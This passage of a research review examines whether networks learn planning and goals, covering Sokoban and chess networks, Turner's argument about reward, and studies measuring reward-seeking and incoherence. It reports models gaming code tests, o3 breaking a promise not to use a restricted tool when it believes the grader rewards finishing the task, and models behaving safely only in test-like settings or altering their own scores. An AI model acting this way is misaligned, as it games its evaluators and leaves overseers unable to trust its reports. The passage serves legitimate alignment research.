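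Look-ahead is weaker evidence of an explicit objective than search is, because a network can represent a future move without having compared it with alternatives. If a network has learned "sacrifice on g8, capture, knight to f7" as a single sequence, it may retrieve the third move together with the first. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

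Cruz tested whether Leela compares alternative lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done, using 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two lines. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Later moves in both lines therefore affected the choice, as they would in a search. But Leela converts its scores for all legal moves into probabilities that add up to 100%, so weakening the support for one move raises the probabilities of the others. Leela would therefore show the same result if it recognized two familiar patterns and scored them independently. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

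A working look-ahead mechanism may not determine which move the network plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors override look-ahead in Leela.

### A Sokoban network that plans

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning they supplied no model of the game's rules and no search procedure.

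Their best-known network is recurrent. Its memory is laid out as a grid like the board, and the network runs the same three layers three times before each move. Each filter combines information from neighbouring squares. The memory persists between moves, so the network can continue a computation it started on an earlier move.

After a billion steps of training, the recurrent network solved 99% of new levels. A large feedforward network, which has no memory, solved 96%, and three networks with a built-in structure for planning solved between 56% and 84%. The recurrent network had trained on levels with four boxes, but it solved only 3.5% fewer levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level.

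Guez and colleagues call this planning because the network can generalise widely, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. The distinction between planning and imitating a planner may hardly matter for predicting behaviour on familiar levels. It matters more for unfamiliar levels, because a real planning procedure may still work where an imitation fails.

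In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same kind of network and examined how it used the extra time. Six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, though waiting more than 16 steps reduced it slightly. In levels that the agent solved only with the wait, its usual mistake without it was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The agent also sometimes delayed on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circular movement itself therefore had little effect,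 and training had probably reinforced it because the extra computation prevented serious mistakes.

Most of the benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of reinforcement learning. With further training, the benefit grew a little more on hard levels and eventually shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent got better at delaying when it needed to, so forcing it to wait helped less.

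### Reading and changing its plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to read the network's plans. For each square, one probe predicts whether a box will later leave it and in which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will later enter the square and from which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets.

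The agent's planned routes matched its later behaviour more closely after each of 15 extra runs through the layers. In some levels, the agent first planned a direct but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others, it swapped the targets of two boxes. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode its plans well.

To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long path. The agent normally chooses the short path. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short path, and its pattern for a move onto the long path. When they made these changes in the last layer, the agent took the long path in 98.8% of trials and pushed the box along the long path in 80.6%.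 Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then located much of the mechanism in the network's parameters. The memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and the paper identifies 59 as path channels, which store parts of planned routes. For example, one is active on squares from which a box will be pushed right. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%.

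Small grids of weights, called plan-extension kernels, extend the routes. If the channel for pushing right is active on one square, a kernel also activates it on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Other kernels extend routes backwards from the target or around corners. Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so usually only the strongest stays active. The kernels therefore encode part of a model of how boxes move, although nobody gave the network one. The researchers found similar structures in four more networks trained from different random starting values.

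### A level with a wrong turn

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the mechanism through a level on a 20 × 20 board whose walls create a dead end. The network starts extending one route forwards from the box and another backwards from the target. The backward route soon reaches a junction where it can continue upwards or turn left. Because this route runs in reverse, the box would move down along the upward branch and right along the left branch.

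The kernels for straight routes have larger weights than those for turns, so the upward option suppresses the other one. The route goes up until it reaches a wall, then turns and reaches a dead end at a second wall.

The second wall produces strongly negative activity in the path channel. The kernels that extend routes also carry this activity back along the squares already covered, which weakens the upward option at the junction. The suppressed alternative is now stronger, and a new route extends from it and meets the route coming from the box, which completes the plan.

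To test this explanation, the researchers forced the activity at the second wall to be positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They made similar changes in cases from 512 other levels where negative activity next to a planned step seemed to be erasing it. The step remained in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves and in 49% of cases in channels for moves coming soon, where negative activity also has other uses.

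This backtracking resembles ordinary search, but the network does not list complete plans and score each one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not search, because they could not find a stored value for each plan and because the levels where waiting helped were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. The 2025 account makes a stronger case for search because it shows competing route segments active at the same time and a mechanism that selects between them. This fits the 2024 definition of search, which allows partial plans, if the strength of the activity counts as an evaluation.

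The same mechanism explains why the network fails on large boards. Its final part works only on the 10 × 10 boards used in training, so the researchers replaced that part with a small probe to test larger ones. The network failed the level with the dead end when it was enlarged to 30 × 30 and 40 × 40. Activity fades as a route gets longer, and after 10 to 15 squares the kernels can no longer extend it. The network also failed on simple zigzag corridors at 16 × 16 and above, no matter how much time it had.

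Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 and the dead-end level up to 40 × 40. With larger factors, the activity could become chaotic or the plan could get stuck in a loop. So the network had learned a procedure that works on larger boards, but its weights were only strong enough for the distances in its training levels. Someone who saw only its failures before the weights were changed might have concluded that it had just memorised short routes.

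### Many local rules in Othello

Othello-GPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow that hears the moves of a game from outside a window and lays out seeds to match the current board.

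Probes can read that board almost perfectly if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Editing the internal board changes which moves the network predicts, so the network uses the board to make its predictions.

An eight-layer Othello-GPT seems to build its accurate internal board from many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than from one general procedure. For example, one rule might mark the discs on b4 and c4 as flipped when a player has just moved to a4 and both of those squares are occupied. The evidence does not rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside these rules, but a bag of heuristics is the more likely explanation so far.

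The network's limited depth may be one reason. A game can last 60 moves, too many for eight layers to process one at a time, so the network may need rules that work in parallel. The transformers that tracked a light switch also worked in parallel, by counting.

Othello-GPT's training also did little to encourage looking ahead, because it did not reward winning and the network can identify legal moves from the current board. A good representation of the board is useful for planning, but its presence in a network is not evidence that the network plans.

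### Recurrence, task and training signal

The Sokoban network, Leela and Othello-GPT differ in architecture, task and training signal, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

Recurrence seems to help because it lets a network repeat the same planning step and keep planning when it has more time. Leela has a fixed number of layers, so it can use extra time only if an outside program adds a search. But recurrence is neither sufficient nor necessary. Guez and colleagues found that a recurrent network whose memory was not laid out as a grid solved only 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a feedforward Sokoban network, and Leela looks ahead without recurrence. This is consistent with the proofs that a few layers can represent long look-ahead.

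The task probably matters too. Sokoban heavily penalises greedy play, and a push affects only nearby squares, which suits filters that combine neighbouring squares. Chess has an opponent and long-range moves, so a plan is harder to build one square at a time. Chess networks can also gain a lot from judging a position without working through any sequence of moves, as in the fortress example.

Game-playing networks can learn without reinforcement learning. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by imitating the recorded results of an earlier network's searches. In Sokoban, reward alone was enough, but variety in the levels was important. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on larger sets did. With 10,000 training levels, their larger network's success rate was 6.5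 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while a smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. The larger network also did about three times as much computation, so its advantage cannot be attributed to the number of parameters alone.

### Whether the objective can be replaced

A programmer could replace the part of Stockfish that scores positions, and the same search would then select moves that lead to a different result. If a trained network contained an objective that was just as separate from its search, that would be strong evidence that the network is a mesa-optimiser.

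Taufeeque and colleagues argue in a 2025 study that activity in the path channels of their Sokoban network works like a learned value function, an estimate of how good each move would be. Targets produce positive activity, obstacles produce negative activity, and the network chooses the strongest option.

This value function also differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, but the activity does not measure a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes only because the pieces extending from the box and target meet sooner. The researchers showed this by drawing two partial routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer route. When they increased the gap in the long route to three squares, it chose the short one. In this respect, the network selects for routes that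 connect quickly. In ordinary levels, this almost always gives the same result as selecting for short routes.

It is less clear whether the network represents its goal separately from its method of planning. It plans new routes when the targets are in different places, but the target positions are part of its input, much like a goal given to a planner in a prompt. The rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be spread across the weights that start routes at boxes and targets, stop routes at walls and choose between routes.

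The steering experiments changed the agents' plans without changing their goal. Bush and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the agent still solved the level. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a poor plan in their 2024 experiments, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. This is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour, since the agent returned to solving the level after a disturbance.

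A more direct test would alter the weights that start routes at targets so that they respond to another kind of square. If the agent then took boxes to those squares with the same skill, including backtracking from dead ends, its objective could be replaced much as Stockfish's can. If its planning failed instead, the goal would be too closely tied to the planning mechanism to replace separately.

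## Training experiments on whether networks acquire goals

Studies of a finished network can show what it computes, but not why training produced that computation rather than another. In training experiments, researchers choose what a network learns from and then put it in a situation where two possible goals lead to different behaviour. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, where the reward is an obvious candidate for the goal a network might acquire.

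### What reward does to a network

It is tempting to assume that an agent trained with rewards will come to want reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against this from the way training works. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, a network with parameters θ takes action a in situation s with probability π_θ(a|s) and earns reward R. The training program then changes the parameters by

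Δθ = η R ∇ log π_θ(a|s)

where η sets the step size and the gradient is the direction that makes action a more probable. R only determines how large the change is. The network need not receive R as an input, and a reward of 10 instead of 1 makes the same change ten times larger. So reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Thoughts about reward become stronger only if they were among those computations.

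Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the presses strengthen rules such as "grab rubbish in the centre of view". The robot might later learn what the button does and get a chance to press it, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to do so. If it already chooses actions by whether rubbish ends up in bins, it even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to put less rubbish away.

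The same point follows from the mathematics. Let p be the probability that an agent acts on a thought about reward, and let R₁ and R₀ be its average reward when it does and doesn't. If one parameter z sets the log odds of p, a step of gradient ascent on average reward changes it by

Δz = η p (1 − p) (R₁ − R₀)

For the same difference in reward, the change is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. At p = 0 the change is zero, no matter how much reward the thought would have led to.

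Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. In Turner's example, which resembles the maze with red doors, only the rewarded goal is red, so training favours heading for red things just as much as earning reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it didn't produce animals whose main aim is to pass on genes. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning ends in a reward-maximising policy, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

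Turner uses "reward optimiser" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Such an agent need not represent reward or carry out a search. The claim is therefore about which goal the agent's behaviour serves, not about how the network chooses its actions.

Turner and Quintin Pope, whose conversations led to the essay, later developed shard theory, the view that an agent's values are a collection of dispositions called shards. Reinforcement forms each shard in particular circumstances, and similar circumstances activate it again. The robot might have one shard that steers it towards bins when it sees litter and another that keeps it away from people. Shards can guide planning as well as produce fixed responses, but the agent doesn't need a single objective that ranks every outcome. Turner has since become less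 attached to the theory, expecting the most important AI systems to be language models with tools and surrounding software rather than networks that are agents in themselves.

The main objections to Turner's argument concern its scope. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting it to model-free policy-gradient methods. This excludes AlphaZero, whose search compares moves by the predicted result of the game, which is also its reward. The essay also did not analyse agents that start out as language models. These agents have read about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have some chance of thinking about reward. Turner also conceded that under broad training, tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets could all reinforce thinking about reward, while each narrower rule would be reinforced only by its own task. Developers now train language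 models in roughly this way.

In a LessWrong review of the essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce reward optimisers, but thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. Järviniemi gives the example of Claude Sonnet 3.7 gaming the automatic tests on its code.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues (2022) provided the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it tended to ignore the coin and run to the right-hand end.

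The result fits Turner's argument. Only the coin had earned a reward, so an agent that pursued reward should have gone to the coin. Training had selected equally for moving right, and the agent learned to do that instead. But a small game-playing network has probably never represented the process that rewards it, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks that can represent it.

An agent can show goal misgeneralisation without having a goal. The agent may represent the end of the level and choose moves that bring it closer, or it may have a habit of moving right and jumping at obstacles. Both would produce the same behaviour in any level where the way forward is to the right. A level where the only route to the end starts by going left could distinguish them, because only an agent with the goal would make the detour. Even a successful detour would not establish that the agent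 searches, since researchers had to examine the weights of the Sokoban network to learn how it found new routes.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Language models can represent the process that scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether reinforcement learning makes models act on this knowledge. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This is broader than Turner's definition because it includes a model that satisfies its grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

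A model that games a test is not necessarily seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' summary of the work, explains that a model might always mark difficult tests as "skip" out of habit, without representing a grader at all. Conversely, a reward-seeker will do honest work if it expects its grader to reward honest work. To identify reward-seeking, researchers have to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

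Telling a model in its prompt what the grader prefers is unreliable, since the model may treat the prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, from a fictional world where the grader has that preference, and continued training the model on them. In one such world, OpenAI's grader prefers Python list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists, to ordinary loops. The documents describe only the grader's preference, not how AI models respond to it, so the model could not simply copy a described response.

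At first, the researchers taught a model one preference at a time, and this did not work. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions, it started using comprehensions, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. A single belief therefore could not reveal whom the model was trying to please. The researchers solved this by teaching two opposite preferences at once, and training a second copy of the model on the reverse. Let G be the grader, D another authority, f a feature such as comprehensions, and R the share of answers that have the feature. The measure is

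Δ_f = logit R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − logit R(G wants the opposite, D wants f)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

To test this measure, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, one copy each to please the user, the grader and the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each copy was trained to please. They also tested a version of the same model that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to game its tests. That version's preference for the grader's style averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

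The researchers then applied the measure to saved versions of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. These came from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On three questions of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions followed the grader's preference over another authority's more than earlier versions did. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the results changed much less. Training therefore didn't just make the model more responsive to authority in general.

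Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. In one fictional world, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column, calculated from these percentages, shows how many times higher the odds of a broken promise were when the grader rewarded finishing the task.

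| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 68 |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke its promise about as often as it had before seeing any of the documents. It became honest only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and it often gave this reason in its chain of thought. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whatever it believed the grader rewarded.

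Documents that merely discuss whether Claude exploits flaws in its scoring can also make it do so more or less often, as Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. The two-copy design cancels any effect that is the same in both copies, but not any bias that arises if documents about graders are more persuasive than documents about leaders. That bias should affect early and late versions about equally, so the increase during training is better evidence of reward-seeking than the result for any single version.

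*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not replicate. This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to say what caused the different result. Still, it is evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not always produce reward-seekers.

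### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for studying why tendencies such as reward-seeking spread during reinforcement learning. It describes how the frequency of a trait, such as thinking about the grader, changes during training, and quantifies the training pressures that make the trait more or less common. This lets researchers measure explanations they previously argued about in words. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

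A simplified calculation, which does not use the framework's own equations, shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model can approach a task in three ways:

- its default way;
- a local habit that helps in only one environment;
- a general strategy of working out what the grader checks.

Measure the odds of the habit and the strategy relative to the default. The habit starts at 1 to 100, and each round of training in its environment doubles its odds. The strategy starts at only 1 to 10,000, and each round multiplies its odds by just 1.5, but a round in any environment counts. After T rounds spread evenly over N environments, the odds are

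habit: 2^(T/N) / 100

strategy: 1.5^T / 10,000

With 24 rounds in total, the results are as follows.

| Environments | Rounds in each | Odds of the local habit | Odds of the general strategy | Share of attempts that use the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 168,000 | 1.7 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 12 | 41 | 1.7 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.64 | 1.7 | 51% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.08 | 1.7 | 61% |

The strategy has the same odds in every row. Variety helps it only by giving each local habit less practice. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019 for why variety favours an internal optimiser. But if the strategy had started at odds of one to a billion, it would still be rare after 24 rounds, however many environments there were.

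*Physics of RL* (2026) examines the same question in an earlier toy model. It finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a lower starting probability if training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor each time.

The calculation assumes that the strategy transfers perfectly between environments and that the habits do not transfer at all. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) describes the more realistic version in *Physics of RL*, where both motivations and skills transfer to the extent that two domains are similar. Only experiments can show how far a habit of thinking about graders transfers from programming to, say, medical advice.

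Trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, so varied training should favour it just as much as reward-seeking. If the two strategies earn the same reward everywhere, training favours neither, and the result depends on which was more common or easier to learn at the start. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where a grader rewards something the user would not want, such as code that passes the tests without working. Whether more varied training produces more reward-seeking therefore depends on how many of the graders have such flaws. With accurate graders, more variety need not increase reward-seeking, but it would not remove it either, since the two strategies would behave identically.

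### How far trained dispositions carry

Reward-seeking can spread in this way only if dispositions learned in one setting transfer to others, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways to behave better on a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits of their behaviour, as one would expect if they had learned a rule for one type of question.

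Other training transferred further. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This may be because these materials teach reasons that apply to many situations, whereas a model can learn examples of correct choices one type at a time.

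Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update summarizes the company's experience and is not a controlled experiment, but it covers much more training than any single study.

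Some evidence also suggests that both good and bad behaviour can transfer broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science and education, and found improvements across many other benchmarks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that language models learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, or changing their own score where the environment let them. Some of these shortcuts spread during further training or became harder to remove. The models' ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so it did not reveal the shortcuts.

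This mixture is roughly what shard theory predicts, since it ties each disposition to situations like those that formed it. But a theory that allows both narrow and broad transfer needs to predict which will occur. The amount and variety of training may partly determine this. Reinforcement learning for capabilities covers a huge number of tasks, so a disposition that helps with all of them is reinforced far more often than one trained on a small set of ethical examples.

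Narrow improvement from alignment training may even be a symptom of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that when developers train a reward-seeker not to misbehave, it may learn only what graders want in that kind of situation. It would then do well on similar tests but not improve elsewhere, just like a model that had learned a narrow rule. Poor transfer from alignment training is therefore not evidence that a model lacks a general goal.

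### Whether reward-seeking is a heuristic or an objective

The late version of o3 used its beliefs about the grader to decide what to do. It could have followed a general rule, "recall what the grader likes and do that", without comparing actions. Or it could have predicted the score for each of several actions and chosen the highest-scoring one, which would make it a mesa-optimiser with the score as its objective. The published experiments cannot distinguish between these two possibilities because the documents directly described which of two options the grader preferred.

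A better test would describe how a grader calculates its score and let the model work out the best answer. Suppose a grader gives 5 points for error handling, 2 for brevity and 2 for comments, and a program can either handle errors, for 5 points, or be short and well commented, for 4. The documents for a second copy of the model would give error handling 3 points and leave the rest unchanged. Error handling would still be worth more than any other single feature, but the alternative would now earn more in total. A model that always picks the feature worth the most points would handle errors in both cases, while one that compares total scores would choose the alternative in the second. If the model kept choosing correctly across many new scoring systems and types of task, a simple rule would become an unlikely explanation, though the model might still be using a learned function that approximates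 the comparison.

Researchers could look inside the model for signs that it compares options. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from those that are harder. Changing the model's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader altered its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model therefore uses that representation, though this does not show that it compares options. In a more decisive experiment, researchers would find the model's predicted score for one option and raise it. If the model then chose that option, and the same intervention worked in unrelated tasks, this would be much like replacing the part of the chess engine Stockfish that scores positions.

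That experiment may not yet be possible in large models. Lindsey's update reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, and that the team is moving to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to serve as a main safeguard. A model might also compare predicted scores on one attempt and follow a habit on the next. Measuring error-incoherence, the share of error that varies between attempts, could help detect this.

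Even if a model did optimise its score, it might want the score as an end or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that several related motivations are at least as plausible as wanting reward on the current task. For instance, a model that wanted developers to deploy it would also try to score well. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who studied o3's reasoning at the end of its capabilities training thinks the correct conclusion about the model's motivation is "we can't tell what it is". The researcher disagrees with a common reaction, that the model was simply seeking reward on the current task.

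These motivations lead to different behaviour only when a score no longer has consequences. Researchers could use synthetic documents to convince a model that one grader still scores its work but that nobody uses the scores to train, select or deploy models. A model that wanted approval as a means to deployment would have no reason to satisfy this grader, while one that wanted approval for its own sake would still try to. A model that satisfied graders out of habit would also keep doing so, which means researchers would need to combine this experiment with the one that varies the points.

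## Measurements of consistency as models grow

If a system pursues one goal, its repeated attempts at a task should aim at the same outcome, and its choices should not contradict each other. Researchers can measure both kinds of consistency without knowing how a system works inside, so they can compare many models of different sizes. The two best-known studies seem to disagree. One found that larger models sometimes make less consistent errors, and the other found that more capable models have more consistent preferences.

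### The hot mess theory

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Sohl-Dickstein gives the example of humans, who seem to be the most intelligent animals yet change their goals and undermine their own plans. He questions the assumption, behind many fears about superintelligent AI, that a more intelligent machine will pursue a single goal more relentlessly.

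Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey on how intelligence relates to coherence, meaning how well one fixed set of goals explains behaviour. Four volunteers made a list of 60 subjects, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence. None of the participants knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

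The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein points out that people may find a clever entity's aims harder to understand and mistake this for incoherence. A less coherent agent can still be more effective. If effectiveness is roughly capability multiplied by the share of it that serves one aim, an agent with a capability of 10 and a share of 0.8 scores 8, while one with a capability of 100 and a share of 0.3 scores 30.

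### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, 4, but all of it is variance because its average answer is correct.

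Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers are right on average. It might change between a smaller and a larger model.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Larger | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

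The larger model has a quarter of the smaller model's error, and its answers vary slightly less. Its error-incoherence is still more than three times as high because its bias fell much more than its variance.

The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family of open models, which go up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge;
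- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result;
- questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

The measurements use at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompts used ten random sets of example questions, with three attempts for each set. The variance therefore includes sensitivity to irrelevant changes in the prompt as well as randomness in the models' choice of words.

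### Length, size and averaging

The clearest result comes from Hägele and colleagues, who sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with length on every task. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so this might only show that difficulty makes answers less stable. To check, the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. Difficulty can't explain this, because both halves contained the same questions. The result still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may write more on attempts where its reasoning has already become confused.

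The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easiest questions, error-incoherence fell as models grew, while on the hardest it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Bias shrank at similar rates in all groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 did not show the rise on hard MMLU questions. Across Qwen3 models and questions, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

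Part of the rise on hard questions may come from the measure itself. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly with probability p and otherwise always picks the same wrong option. With squared error, which is one of the versions the researchers used, the calculation gives

error = 2(1 − p)

variance = 2p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = p

If a model's accuracy on this question improves from 10% to 50%, its score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, although its mistakes are identical throughout. Larger models often improve like this on hard questions, from nearly always wrong to sometimes right. But on easy questions, they may eliminate the occasional slips and leave only a few questions that they consistently get wrong, which would lower the total.

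Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance of an average of E attempts fell in proportion to 1/E, as expected in theory, while the bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the table, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.08 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.33. This works for exam questions, but an agent cannot average actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

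Raising the reasoning budget in a model's settings also made errors slightly more consistent, except for Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect this is because a larger budget gives a model more room to check and correct itself on every attempt. The increase was much smaller than the drop in consistency from naturally short attempts to naturally long ones.

### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

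In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, to see whether they would learn its target or its reliability first. The optimiser was an ordinary program that looks for the lowest point of

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

This function has four inputs and is shaped like a long, narrow bowl with its lowest point at b. At each step, the program moves a fixed distance in the steepest downhill direction. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position, both written as digits. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps using its own predictions, so any error in one step carried over into the next.

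Larger transformers finished closer to the bottom, and their bias fell faster than their variance. If this continued, variance would come to dominate. Let N be the number of parameters and suppose bias² shrinks like N^(−α) and variance like N^(−β). Then

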